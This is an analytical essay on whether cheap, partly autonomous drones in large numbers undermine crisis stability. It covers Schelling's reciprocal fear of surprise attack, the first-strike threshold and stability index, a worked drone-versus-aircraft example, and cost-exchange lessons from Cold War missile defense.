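# Cheap autonomous weapons in large numbers, crisis stability and the incentive to strike first

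## What crisis stability and cheap autonomous mass mean

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis would gain enough from attacking first to want to do so. American strategists worked out the idea in the late 1950s, when they were worried about nuclear bombers and missiles. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, armies have fought with millions of cheap drones, and scholars and military planners have begun to ask whether such weapons could bring back the same problem in a new form. A state that could lose bombers, warships or radars to a wave of expendable machines might feel pressed to attack before its opponent does. Public debate tends to blur several ideas that are needed to judge whether it would.

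### Crisis stability and its neighbors

The classic statement is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1958 paper, "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack." As the nonproliferation scholar Pollack recounted in a 2017 talk, Schelling began with a homeowner and a burglar who come upon each other, both armed. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he expects the other to shoot, and each knows that the other is reasoning the same way. Schelling argued that a temptation to strike first, though "too small by itself to motivate an attack," could grow through these cycles of expectation until war broke out, even though both sides preferred peace. The exact conditions depend on payoffs and probabilities, but similar expectations did shape Soviet war plans in the 1960s. According to Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), those plans rested entirely on preempting an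 American attack, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned to preempt as well.

Acton defines a crisis as stable if neither side has, or believes it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. Under this definition, a state that attacks to seize territory, with no fear of being hit first, is not an example of crisis instability. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, a University of Maryland paper, drops the restriction to nuclear weapons and requires only that the parties have no incentive to preempt or escalate. That wider definition suits drones better. Acton's approach could also include them, since he argues that any full account must cover conventional weapons able to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces.

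He also separates crisis stability from first-strike stability, which concerns only technical factors such as how well missile silos withstand attack, how accurate the missiles are and how good the defenses are. Cold War analysts modeled these factors at length because they could measure them. But a crisis can also go wrong through panic, bad advice or a misread signal, which they could not measure, so first-strike stability is necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient. For the same reason, comparing drone inventories is not enough to judge whether a crisis would be stable.

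Deterrence is broader than crisis stability. *The Space Enterprise and Integrated Deterrence* (Mazarr, Langeland and colleagues, 2024) defines it as using threats and promises to stop another party from doing something. A deterrent threat affects whether an opponent wants to attack at all, while crisis stability concerns what happens once war already looks likely and each side must decide whether to wait. Strengthening one can weaken the other. A country that prepares to launch its missiles on warning of an incoming attack helps deter such an attack, but as Pollack points out, it also creates a risk that a false warning will start a nuclear war.

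Arms-race stability plays out over years rather than hours. Acton defines it as the absence of any incentive for states to enlarge or improve their nuclear forces out of fear that an opponent would gain by striking first in a future crisis. He gives the example of Nikita Khrushchev, who learned in early 1962 that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. The news seems to have contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba. Smaller arsenals do not always make crises calmer. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) concluded that merely cutting American and Soviet offensive forces might increase first-strike instability, because the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more than the totals.

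Crisis stability is also different from peace. Officials sometimes use the looser phrase "strategic stability" to mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, or even friendly relations, and critics have objected that politics causes wars, not the arrangement of missiles. Acton agrees with the critics about politics, but argues that if relations break down for any reason, it is better that nobody feels forced to shoot first. A large war can also go on while the nuclear level stays stable. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a roundtable on emerging technologies, offer the war in Ukraine as a possible instance of the stability-instability paradox, in which mutual fear of nuclear escalation leaves room for serious violence below the nuclear level.

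### Preemption and prevention, denial and punishment

*Striking First*, a RAND study, distinguishes *preemptive* from *preventive* attacks by motive, though governments often use the terms interchangeably. A state preempts when it believes its adversary is about to attack and would rather strike first than second. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example, and there are few others. A state wages preventive war when it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the balance of forces to shift against it. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq was preventive. No Iraqi attack was imminent, but Israel feared what the reactor would make possible.

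Schelling's loop is about preemption. Prevention enters the subject when one side thinks that its advantage, or its opponent's weakness, will not last.

Governments have a reason to call their attacks preemptive rather than preventive, since international law accepts truly preemptive attack as self-defense and usually rejects preventive attack. In March 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, defended the American attack on Iran as a response to an imminent threat. He said that Israel was about to strike and that Iran would have responded by hitting American forces. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* rejected this argument on the grounds that the United States had jointly planned the Israeli strike for months and could not claim self-defense against retaliation for its own operation. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Preemptive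 and Preventive Wars* classes the earlier Israeli and American strikes on Iran, in June 2025, as preventive. So when a government calls its attack preemptive, that is weak evidence that it attacked because it feared an imminent strike.

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. Mazarr and colleagues give the example of NATO building up forces in the Baltic states so that a Russian invasion would be difficult. Deterrence by punishment, such as a nuclear threat, discourages an attack by threatening to hurt the aggressor whether or not the attack succeeds. A state could buy drones for either purpose, to sink an invasion fleet or to burn the aggressor's refineries.

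### Cheap, numerous and partly autonomous

Cheap autonomous mass means large numbers of low-cost, expendable weapons that carry out some or all of their mission without human control. A type of weapon can be cheap, autonomous or numerous without being the other two.

The best-known version of the idea is "precise mass", the combination of accuracy and large numbers described by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. In the Second World War, fewer than a fifth of bombs landed within 1,000 feet of their targets, according to *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024), so air forces needed fleets of bombers to be sure of hitting one factory. Guided weapons removed that need, but they cost so much that even the United States bought few, and for half a century rich militaries gave up numbers to get accuracy. In *The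 Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* (2026), Horowitz attributes the change since then to commercial manufacturing, advances in artificial intelligence and autonomy, and the spread of once-rare guidance technology. Together, these allow almost any state, and some militant groups, to have both accuracy and numbers.

This account depends heavily on precision, which requires little machine intelligence. Horowitz remarked in *Are We Ready?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast series, that Ukraine shows nobody needs a chatbot to launch a precision weapon. Precise mass and autonomous mass overlap, but a force can have a great deal of precise mass with very little autonomy.

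"Cheap" is a relative term. A small tactical drone can cost a few hundred dollars. Davis (2025) writes in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that for the cost of one Javelin, the American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, an army can build more than 130 first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies using video from the drone's camera. Davis adds that even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the money still buys thirteen times the effect. Horowitz estimates that one-way attack drones of the kind the Houthis of Yemen fired at ships in the Red Sea, which fly to a target and destroy themselves there, cost between $20,000 and perhaps $50,000. The US Navy's planned "low-cost" cruise missile costs just under $400,000, which is cheap only compared with missiles that cost $1 million or more. The *Defiant*, an American test ship built to sail without a crew, costs about $25 million without weapons,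 so an uncrewed machine is not necessarily expendable.

Ukraine can make about four million drones a year. Horowitz and Schwartz compare this with the roughly 300,000 military aircraft that the United States built in all of the Second World War, though most of the Ukrainian drones are tiny by comparison. Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month. In a long war, the rate of replacement therefore matters more than the stockpile. Horowitz, borrowing from the defense executive Mike Benitez, defines affordable mass as the ability to replace losses as fast as they are likely to occur.

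**Autonomy** is most usefully judged by which parts of the job a person still does. The table places four kinds of system on both scales.

| System | Rough price | What a person does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted first-person-view drone | A few hundred dollars and up | Finds the target and flies the drone into it | Keeps itself level in the air |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Somewhat more than a piloted one | Flies it close and selects the target | Steers the last stretch alone |
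| Shahed-type one-way attack drone | $20,000–50,000 | Enters the coordinates before launch | Flies to them with no pilot |
| Coordinated swarm | Depends on the drones in it | Sets the mission | Shares information, divides the work and adapts |

The basic Shahed-136, the Iranian design that Russia has fired at Ukraine by the thousand, flies without anyone steering it after launch, so in one sense it is more autonomous than a piloted drone that costs a hundredth as much. But it makes no decisions, and if the target has moved, it hits the place where the target used to be. That limits it to stationary targets such as power stations, radars and parked aircraft. A drone with terminal guidance can follow a moving vehicle over the last stretch even after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. Jamming is the main reason militaries want more autonomy. Horowitz told the Council on Foreign Relations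 that electronic warfare would make autonomy in some ways inevitable in a war between the United States and China, since a weapon that depends on a radio link is useless without it.

Most drones in today's wars are only partly autonomous. A person chooses the target, and very often flies the drone all the way to it. Davis reported in December 2025 that low-cost drones in Ukraine were using artificial intelligence to spot and track vehicles, and in some cases for terminal guidance, but most of the image analysis still ran on computers on the ground because the drones lacked the electricity to do it onboard. A drone could lift a top-end AI chip and a spare battery, which together weighed about 1.5 kilograms, but its onboard power would run the chip for roughly ten seconds.

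Swarms were further off. In the strict sense, a swarm is a group of at least three drones that coordinate among themselves and adjust as conditions change, so a hundred drones with a hundred pilots do not qualify. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, reported in autumn 2025 that Ukrainian units had used swarming software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian and Ukrainian drones, said that the components existed but had not yet been combined into a real swarm. He doubted whether the software could adapt to a changing battlefield. In a widely watched Chinese test in 2022, dozens of drones flew through a bamboo forest, but not under fire. Even Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases, which used more than 100 first-person-view drones, relied heavily on human direction.

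As of late 2026, those accounts are about a year old, and they probably understate what the newest drones can do, because AI software has improved quickly since. The wars of 2026 have shown more signs of existing weapons being copied widely than of a break with earlier warfare. In the war with Iran, the United States used its first precise-mass weapon, the Low-Cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, which engineers had derived from Iran's Shahed drone. Horowitz, who wants the US Navy to buy autonomous warships in quantity, conceded in May that the Navy still had to show they would work reliably under jamming, cyberattack and the loss of satellite navigation.

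### Three claims that often travel together

People who fear that cheap drones will make war more likely usually argue that attack has become cheaper than defense, that expensive military assets are therefore vulnerable, and that the side that strikes first therefore wins. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the next is false.

Horowitz and Schwartz call it a losing proposition over time for a defender to stop drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars with interceptor missiles that cost a million or more. They also hold that submarines and stealthy aircraft can survive in the same era, because an attacker cannot destroy what it cannot find, however precise or numerous its weapons. A defender could therefore spend ruinous sums on interceptors without its submarines at sea becoming any more vulnerable.

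Fragile assets do not guarantee a first-strike advantage, which is how much better a side does by attacking first than by being attacked first. Suppose two navies could each sink the other's carriers with drones hidden in thousands of trucks and sheds. The side that lost its carriers on the first morning would still have most of its drones and could sink the attacker's carriers by evening, so attacking first would gain little. Even where the military gain is large, political damage may outweigh it. According to *Striking First*, Israel had considerable military advantages to win by preempting Egypt in October 1973, but its leaders judged that the political damage would be greater and let Egypt attack first.

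## When fear of attack makes attacking first rational

A government considering preemption has to compare how it would fare if it struck first with how it would fare if it waited, as Israel's did in 1973. Schelling expressed this comparison mathematically in his 1958 paper, and RAND analysts later turned it into an index of nuclear stability. The mathematics is simple enough to follow with made-up numbers, and it helps identify what cheap drones would have to change to make a first strike attractive.

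### The threshold for striking first

Suppose a government in a crisis must either strike now or wait. Let P stand for how well it does if peace holds, F for how well it does if it strikes first, and S for how well it does if the other side strikes first. Let p be the chance that the other side will attack. A government that strikes gets F. A government that waits gets S with probability p and P otherwise, so its expected result is p × S + (1 − p) × P. Striking is the better choice when

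p > (P − F) / (P − S)

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, described the condition in terms of two possible mistakes. A government can attack when the other side would have held back, or wait when the other side is about to attack. If peace is worth 0, striking first −60 and being struck first −100, then attacking by mistake leaves the government 60 worse off, and waiting by mistake leaves it 40 worse off. Striking first makes sense only if the odds of an enemy attack are higher than 60 to 40, which means a probability above 0.60.

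| Situation (peace = 0) | Striking first (F) | Being struck first (S) | Strike if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −60 | −100 | 0.60 |
| Own forces become more exposed | −60 | −150 | 0.40 |
| The enemy's forces become more exposed too | −40 | −150 | 0.27 |
| Own forces disperse, and the enemy's are as in the starting case | −60 | −70 | 0.86 |

War is worse than peace in every row, yet in the third row a government that sees a one-in-three chance of being attacked should attack first. A government that expects to gain from war, so that F is higher than P, would attack even if it did not fear its opponent, which is ordinary aggression. If striking first is no better than being struck first, the threshold reaches 1, and a government has no reason to preempt even when it is certain to be attacked.

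If one side leaves its bombers in the open, it has more to lose by waiting, and its opponent has more to gain by striking. This lowers the threshold of fear at which striking first becomes rational for each government. Dispersing the bombers raises both thresholds, so a state that protects its own forces also gives its opponent less reason to attack.

The formula simplifies by assigning a first strike the same value whether or not the enemy was about to attack. To use it, the government must also estimate p, which is difficult because p depends on what the other side is thinking about the same problem.

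### When suspicion feeds on itself

Schelling wanted to know whether that mutual guessing could drive p upward without limit, in a spiral he summarized as "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must." He first considered assigning a separate probability to each layer of suspicion: the chance that the enemy wants war, the chance that the enemy thinks we do, the chance that the enemy thinks we think he does, and so on. He gave this up because nothing connected one layer to the next, so each probability would have been a separate guess.

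He then tried a game in which both sides prefer peace but each has a known chance of attacking anyway, through madness, accident or a misjudgment of its interests. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. When the chance of an irrational attack is 20 percent on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.40, so both wait. At 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.10, so both attack. Attacking becomes the better choice when the chance exceeds 50 percent.

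If both governments are calm and well informed, fear of attack does not make war more likely below that point, because each side can see that the other is not frightened enough to attack. Above it, war is certain, even if only one side is likely to attack irrationally. Suppose that side A has an 80 percent chance of attacking irrationally and side B only 20 percent. B attacks in self-defense. A had little to fear from B at first, but A can predict B's reaction and attacks as well.

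Schelling found the gradual spiral only when he stopped assuming that both sides calculate calmly. A frightened homeowner becomes somewhat more likely to shoot a burglar without deciding to. The burglar sees this and becomes more nervous too, and the danger rises step by step. A committee can behave the same way if its members have different thresholds for attacking and chance decides who turns up to vote.

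Warning systems can produce the spiral even when the people in charge are rational. A radar operator may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft, and with the same equipment, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. As the danger of attack grows, a sensible commander accepts weaker evidence before responding. This makes a mistaken attack more likely, so the other side starts accepting weaker evidence too.

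Whether the process stops depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side raises its chance of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point for every point the other's rises. If something then raises the first side's chance by one point, the reactions increase that rise to about 1.3 points and stop there. If each side reacted by more than one point for every point, the growth would not stop. Schelling also noticed an opposing effect. If the opponent becomes harder to surprise, a mistaken attack on him has worse consequences, so a commander has reason to demand better evidence before attacking.

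*Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) traces the problem Schelling had in mind to the American effort to protect bombers by getting them off the ground quickly. By October 1957 the Strategic Air Command was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. Under a procedure called "fail-safe," crews would take off on an early warning but continue to their targets only if they received a further order. When the command's chief explained this in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for an attack and launch their own. That month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cited a press report that American bombers had taken off after radar picked up meteorites and birds. He imagined two bomber fleets meeting over the Arctic, each concluding that the other side had started a war.

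Wilson argues that Schelling took the idea of stability less from game theory than from his training as an economist in the 1940s, when he modeled how national income settles after a shock. Other strategists, especially Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, then applied the word to policies they already favored, such as protecting bombers and missiles so that they could retaliate. This history is a reason to be careful with claims that logic alone proves a particular weapon "stabilizing." It does not affect the threshold calculation, which depends only on its inputs.

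Both governments would be safer if their warning systems were less prone to false alarms, but neither can check how much evidence the other's officers will require before treating an alarm as real. Schelling therefore looked for remedies that an opponent can see. A state could give up some of its ability to attack by surprise, or even pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two business partners who distrust each other and each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

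Drones make it harder to rely on warning of an attack. A bomber crossing the Arctic took hours to arrive, while a drone launched from a truck near the runway may take a few minutes. A commander who relies on warning would have to act on very little evidence. Shelters, dispersal and spare aircraft can help his force survive even if he guesses wrong.

### The first-strike stability index

In the late 1980s, the RAND analysts Glenn Kent and David Thaler tried to quantify the incentive to strike first for the American and Soviet nuclear forces. Kent and colleagues (1988) regarded first-strike stability as a more demanding test than deterrence, and concluded that the forces of the day were not unduly unstable by that test. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) extended the method to missile defense and found that it would generally reduce stability.

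The index compares, for each side, the cost of striking first with the cost of being struck first, and multiplies the two ratios:

Index = (A's cost of striking first / A's cost of being struck first) × (B's cost of striking first / B's cost of being struck first)

The index runs from near 0, when going first makes a great deal of difference, to near 1, when it makes little. If peace involves no losses, each ratio equals that side's threshold in the formula above. If both sides match the first row of the table, the index is 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36. It falls to about 0.07 if both match the third row and rises to about 0.73 if both match the last.

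Canavan (2001), working at Los Alamos National Laboratory, used a product of the same form in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*. He counted as losses both the damage a side suffers and the damage it wanted to inflict but could not. In one calculation, each side had 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 that could survive an attack, and Canavan increased the number of warheads on each vulnerable missile. By the time each carried three, the ratio for each side had fallen to about 0.6 and the index to about 0.4. The vulnerable missiles had become more valuable targets, though no easier to hit, so the side that struck first destroyed more of the other's ability to retaliate. An airfield packed with bombers gives an attacker the same opportunity.

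Canavan also considered the case where neither side knows which will be able to strike first. With five warheads on each vulnerable missile, a side's loss was 0.33 if it struck first, 0.74 if it was struck first and 0.38 if there was peace. Peace carried a loss because Canavan counted the damage a side had wanted to do but had not done. A side with an even chance of going first faced an average loss of about 0.54, which is worse than peace, so it would want to enter such a confrontation only if it was more than 88 percent sure of striking first. But once it had the opportunity, it would strike, mainly to avoid being struck first. Drones already hidden near an enemy's airfields might make a government that sure of striking first, unless it suspected that the enemy had done the same.

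The index measures how much a government would have to fear attack before striking first, but not how much it does fear one, because it has no term for p, the chance that the other side will attack. Multiplying the ratios can also hide a large difference between the two sides. Thresholds of 0.90 and 0.40 give the same index as two thresholds of 0.60, though Schelling's argument implies that one side with a low threshold is enough to start a war.

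The RAND analyst Paul Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, thought that such calculations gave too much weight to weapons and too little to the people who decide. He and his colleagues wrote short stories that led plausibly to a nuclear first strike, compared them with psychological research on bad decisions, and sorted the reasons for striking. Most involved desperation or fatalism. A leader might conclude that total war was inevitable, that the enemy would almost certainly go first, or that striking was the only chance of survival, however small. Davis expected leaders under such stress to judge the options they rejected by the worst case and desperate ones by the best case, rather than using the averages that analysts use in peacetime.

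Davis also saw grounds for optimism, because political leaders are seldom overawed by technical military calculations, many seek advice from several people, and most care enormously about saving even a small part of their country from destruction. He was less confident about military commanders who might receive the authority to strike and see their job as completing a mission. His work consists of scenarios and psychology, so it cannot show how often leaders would reason badly, but he identifies the quantity that an index omits. A leader who believes that war is inevitable has set p close to 1, so almost any first-strike advantage is large enough to make attacking first rational.

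### A worked example: aircraft and drones

Cheap drones would affect F and S in this calculation. In a hypothetical example, two rival states each have 100 aircraft parked in the open and 500 drones hidden within reach of the other's airfields. One state launches a surprise attack, sending five drones at each aircraft, and each drone has a 10 percent chance of destroying its target. An aircraft survives with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the attack destroys about 41 aircraft. If shelters cut each drone's chance to 2 percent, about 90 percent of the aircraft survive and the attack destroys only about 10.

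This is the same survival formula that Canavan applied to warheads and missiles, and it assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently. If one jammer could stop all of them, the whole attack would depend on whether the jammer worked. In the extreme case, with a 10 percent chance that every drone works and a 90 percent chance that none does, the average loss would be 10 aircraft, but nine times out of ten the attacker would have started a war without destroying anything.

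Striking first by surprise gains the attacker nothing if its own aircraft are still parked, because the victim still has 500 drones and can destroy about 41 of those aircraft in return. Each side ends with 59 aircraft and no drones.

| What happens | Victim's losses | Attacker's losses | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aircraft stay parked and the victim's drones survive | 41 | 41 | 0 |
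| Attacker moves its aircraft out of reach beforehand | 41 | 0 | 41 |
| Attacker also destroys half of the victim's drones | 41 | 23 | 18 |
| Attacker also destroys all of the victim's drones | 41 | 0 | 41 |
| Both sides use shelters and the victim's drones survive | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The advantage persists only if the attacker has moved its own aircraft beforehand or has destroyed the victim's drones. Destroying half the drones reduces the victim's retaliation by less than half, to 23 aircraft, because fewer drones are wasted on aircraft that are already wrecked. To reduce the retaliation to 10 aircraft, the attacker would have to find and destroy 400 of the 500 drones. That would be hard if the drones were scattered among trucks and sheds, but much easier if they were in one depot.

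These results can go back into the threshold formula. Suppose that each side loses 30 points in a war, plus one point for every aircraft destroyed. If both fleets are parked and both sides' drones would survive, each side loses 71 points whether it strikes first or is struck first. The threshold is 1, so fear gives neither side a reason to attack. If one side can secretly move its aircraft, it loses only 30 points by striking first but still loses 71 if struck first, so its threshold drops to 0.42. Shelters would reduce the loss from being struck first to 40 points and raise that threshold to 0.75, even though the side could still move its aircraft in secret.

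A planned attack is harder to deter with surviving drones, because the attacker knows the date and can try to have its aircraft in the air or elsewhere when retaliation comes. But it has to move them unnoticed. If the other side sees a hundred aircraft leave their bases, it may move its own, leaving the first strike few targets. It may also mistake a routine dispersal for the start of an attack and strike at once, the kind of false alarm Schelling illustrated with seagulls.

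Retaliation also takes time and needs someone to order it. An attacker might use a few hours of air superiority to seize ground or sink ships before the victim's drones arrived. If only one headquarters could order retaliation and the attacker destroyed it, the drones could survive but never fly. The example therefore shows that surviving drones can cancel the advantage of striking first, but not that they always would.

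Adding drones on both sides does not by itself determine whether striking first is rational. If each side had 1,000, a surprise attack would destroy about 65 aircraft, and so would the response. Schelling argued that concern about surprise attack can justify allowing more missiles, the reverse of the usual disarmament answer, because retaliation depends on how many survive the enemy's first strike. Exposed aircraft create a temptation to strike, but surviving drones can remove it. To judge which effect is stronger at air bases within range of Taiwan, or anywhere else, one would need to know which aircraft could move in time and how many drones an enemy could find, as well as how many drones each side has.

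### Why preemptive wars are rare

Critics of this argument can point out that states rarely strike first out of fear of attack. In a 2003 essay also called *Striking First*, the political scientist Richard Betts cited a study by Dan Reiter that found only three preemptive wars in the previous century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and Israel's attack in 1967. Betts attributed this rarity to the difficulty of knowing what an enemy's preparations mean. A government may move troops toward a border because it plans to attack or because it is afraid. A state that strikes first therefore accepts the certain harm of a war to prevent an attack that might never have come.

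Betts wrote that preemption makes sense if a government has reliable intelligence that an attack is coming and if striking first would reduce the damage. He called these "two big ifs." In the formula, the first means a high value of p, and the second means that striking first gives a clearly better result than S. He thought only the 1967 war met both conditions. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, the circumstantial evidence of a coming attack was as good as such evidence gets, and Israel could not keep its reservists mobilized for long without risking economic collapse. In Korea, China feared that American troops would cross its border, but Betts thought they almost certainly would not have done so. In 1914 the European powers badly overestimated what they would gain by moving first because they hoped for a short, successful war.

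*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) estimates that 29 percent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 percent depending on the coding rules. The databases do not record how imminent the threat was, so Lindley could not separate the two kinds. He instead counted wars in which a state that was content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His estimate is compatible with Reiter's handful of preemptive wars if most of the others were preventive. It also gives the critics some support, because Lindley classed the remaining 71 percent as wars to overturn the existing order, and those wars began with a political demand.

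Judging by the record, cheap drones are unlikely to cause wars between states that have no serious quarrel. The record is weaker evidence of what they would do in a crisis that politics had already produced, partly because the Cold War is a poor test. Betts noted that strategists of that period were mainly concerned with avoiding conditions that could lead to mistaken preemption. If governments stayed calm partly because they had spent heavily on protected forces, their calm does not predict how governments would behave with bombers standing in the open within reach of hidden drones. The rarity of preemptive wars is also of limited comfort, because one of the three cases was the First World War.

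Small first-strike advantages can make war more likely even when nobody preempts. According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, the advantages of striking first rarely outweigh the costs of war, but they shrink the range of settlements that both sides would accept. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each at least 40. Now suppose whoever attacks first wins 55 percent of the time. Each can expect 45 from attacking, so both would accept only divisions that give each between 45 and 55. At 60 percent, only an equal split would be acceptable to both, and above that no division would be. When the range is narrower, smaller mistakes can prevent a settlement, so a dispute that diplomats could once have settled may end in war because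 one side overrated its army or misread the other's resolve.

Powell (2006) treats preemptive and preventive war as the same kind of commitment problem, in which large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down. Applied to a first strike, this means that each state would like to promise not to attack, but neither can rely on the other's promise if the other would suddenly become much stronger by attacking. On this view, the underlying dispute is political, and exposed weapons make it harder to settle.

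Governments also act on mistaken beliefs about weapons. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera argues that real first-strike advantages are rare today but that policymakers often believe in them, and he blames this misperception for many modern wars. Successful drone raids could encourage the same mistake. A government that has watched film of burning bombers may count the 41 aircraft it would destroy by striking first but overlook the 41 it would lose in return.

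## The cost-exchange ratio and what missile defense taught about it

People who argue that cheap drones have changed war often start by noting that a defender fires a missile worth millions at a machine worth thousands. American analysts were comparing prices this way in the 1960s, when they argued over whether to build defenses against nuclear missiles. Their debate produced better ways of counting the cost and showed how much a simple price comparison can overstate or understate the defender's disadvantage.

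### What the ratio measures

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one attacking weapon, divided by what that weapon cost the attacker:

Cost-exchange ratio = (interceptors fired per incoming weapon × price of one interceptor) / price of the attacking weapon

Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defense officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, puts the price of a PAC-3 MSE, a Patriot interceptor, at $4 million. A crew that fires two of them at a $35,000 drone spends $8 million, a cost-exchange ratio of about 229 to 1. If an attacker bought $100 million of these drones and the defender fired two interceptors at each, the defender would spend almost $23 billion.

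The cost-exchange ratio is very sensitive to the price of the drone. During the Houthi attacks on Red Sea shipping, news reports often compared the US Navy's $2 million Standard Missile-2 with a $2,000 drone, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, by Wes Rumbaugh of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites some evidence that such estimates understate the cost of Houthi weapons. If the drone cost $20,000, the ratio would be 100 to 1.

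A crew cannot decide whether to fire from the cost-exchange ratio alone, even if the ratio is accurate. Suppose the $35,000 drone has a 30 percent chance of destroying a $100 million radar. The expected loss is $30 million, so spending $8 million to prevent it is worthwhile, even though that is 229 times the price of the drone. Firing would be worth the money at any chance above 8 percent. The drone's price does not enter this calculation, but it affects how long the defender can afford to keep firing if the attacker keeps sending drones.

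### Kent's 1964 study

In the early 1960s the Pentagon's research director, Harold Brown, asked Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general who later helped devise the stability index, to compare all the ways of limiting the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack. Kent's study, *Damage Limiting* (1964), made projections for 1970 and covered shelters, missile defense, bomber defense and strikes on Soviet missiles before they were launched.

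The missile defense was Nike-X, a planned system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptors around American cities. Each interceptor would cost $1.25 million and each reliable Soviet missile $25 million, so by the simple formula, using two interceptors per missile would give a ratio of 1 to 10 in the defender's favor. But Kent found that Nike-X would cost the United States far more than the Soviet Union would have to spend to overcome it.

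One reason was decoys. Kent assumed that a missile aimed at a defended city would carry ten other objects along with its warhead. Firing two interceptors at each of the eleven would cost $27.5 million, already more than the missile. In a design that protected thirty target areas against 400 missiles, radars and related installations cost about $12 billion, compared with $4.9 billion for some 3,900 interceptors. The Soviets could also choose their targets after seeing where the defenses were. Their best plan was to hit undefended cities until the damage per missile there fell below what they could expect at a defended one.

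Kent therefore asked how much more the United States would have to spend, each time the Soviets added a missile, to keep the same share of its industry intact.

| Share of US industry surviving | Cost of offsetting one more Soviet missile | Ratio to the missile's $25 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80 million | 3.2 to 1 |
| 60% | $140 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| 70% | $260 million | 10.4 to 1 |
| 80% | $500 million | 20 to 1 |

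These figures are for a defense designed for a 400-missile attack. According to the study, the ratios at the lower levels of survival would improve if planners redesigned the defense for each size of attack. The Soviet Union faced the same problem. To keep 40 to 70 percent of its industry, it would have had to spend roughly two to five dollars for every dollar the United States added to its attack.

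Passive defenses were the cheapest protection. Fallout shelters costing $5.8 billion would have raised the share of Americans surviving a 400-missile attack from 30 to 52 percent. Another $9.3 billion for missile and bomber defenses would have raised it only to 58 percent.

The ratio also fell sharply if American missiles could destroy Soviet ones on the ground. With three Soviet missiles at each site, a single American warhead might destroy all three, so offsetting an extra dollar of Soviet spending cost the United States only about 90 cents, even at 70 percent survival. The Soviets could undo much of this by putting only one missile at each site, which raised the cost of the same protection to three dollars for each Soviet dollar. The calculation also depended on the missiles still being in their silos when the American strike arrived, either because the United States had struck first or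 because the Soviets had held back the missiles meant for cities.

In the introduction to Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), his RAND colleagues give the study's main conclusion as offense dominance, meaning that the Soviets could overwhelm any American spending on damage limitation with a larger attack that cost less. They credit the study with moving American policy away from limiting damage and toward forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Their summary fits the defense of cities well but is too sweeping for the case of clustered Soviet missiles, where the study's own figures put the two sides nearly level.

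### Cost-effective at the margin

Two decades later, President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative revived the hope of a shield against Soviet missiles. In 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms negotiations, proposed that any such defense be effective, able to survive attack, and "cost effective at the margin." He explained that adding to the defense had to be cheap enough that the Soviets would have no incentive to add missiles to overcome it. Otherwise, the defense would encourage them to build more missiles and countermeasures.

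"At the margin" means that only the cost of additions counts. Suppose a country has already spent $1 billion on radars, and each further missile costs the attacker $10 million to add and the defender $5 million to stop. The defense meets Nitze's criterion because each added missile costs less to stop than to add, even though the defender's average cost against twenty missiles, including the radars, is $55 million per missile. Nike-X was the opposite case, because its interceptor was cheap but stopping each additional missile was expensive.

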